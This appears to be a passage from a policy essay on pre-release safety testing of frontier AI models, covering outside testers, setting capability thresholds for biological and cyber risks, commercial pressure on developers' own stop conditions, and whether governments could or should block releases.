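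Outside testing and published results depend less on jurisdiction. Two Western institutes tested Kimi K3 and published their findings without any authority over Moonshot. But they had to use its API, and they couldn't have required Moonshot to share the weights or to publish the version they tested. Foreign developers may also accept some of these conditions voluntarily. Z.ai has endorsed a framework under which developers suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line. This is a good sign, but it doesn't show that Z.ai would suspend the release of a flagship model.

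Amodei concedes that testing would be effective only if it were global and even the Chinese government took part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them. That is plausible, but cooperation against cyberattacks looks harder, since several governments carry them out and may not want inspectors to measure their tools.

### Can anyone set the thresholds?

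Experts disagree about how much capability is too much. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet automate the creation of a biological threat. But they studied different kinds of AI, and RAND was much more worried about how fast language models were approaching expert performance. One report seems to support continued monitoring and the other more active prevention, so a regulator who read both would still have to choose where to set the limit.

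Choosing the limit is easier if crossing it leads to a postponement and an outside review, as in the red zone, rather than a permanent ban. A limit set too low then causes some unnecessary delay, while one set too high may allow the release of a dangerous model that nobody can recall, which is an argument for erring on the low side. Tse and colleagues likewise advise setting more cautious triggers for open models than for closed ones.

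The difficulty of agreeing on a threshold also affects only the stop conditions. A government without one could still require developers to give testers full access, publish the version they tested and report the results. After a few releases, it would have much better information for choosing a threshold. An imperfect public threshold is also better than a secret one, because developers can plan for it and outsiders can criticise it.

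### Would commercial pressure win anyway?

A developer that writes its own stop conditions can rewrite them when keeping them would hurt its business. The conditional date is the most vulnerable to this, because customers, investors and rivals notice a missed release. A developer could also weaken the testing by choosing friendly testers or giving them too little time, so Amodei's proposal to license testers seems better than letting companies pick their own.

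Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment, although it says no incident forced it to. This is some evidence that a leading company will accept a delay. But Anthropic doesn't sell open weights, while Mistral's customers chose Mistral partly because they expected to get the weights. Amodei doubts that voluntary action is enough, because one company that defects can put the public at risk.

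A legal requirement would protect careful developers from losing customers to careless ones, at least within the same market. An incentive could also help. Under the Manhattan Institute's trade, for instance, a company could keep its antitrust protection if its model failed an honest test, provided it gave the evaluators full access and let them publish the results. The company would lose less by reporting a danger, and it couldn't use a vague failure as an excuse to withhold its weights.

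If the government could block a release, officials might use that power to favour or punish a company. Written stop conditions and published results would help a developer challenge such a decision. For now, such a power is hypothetical in the United States. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to work on AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.
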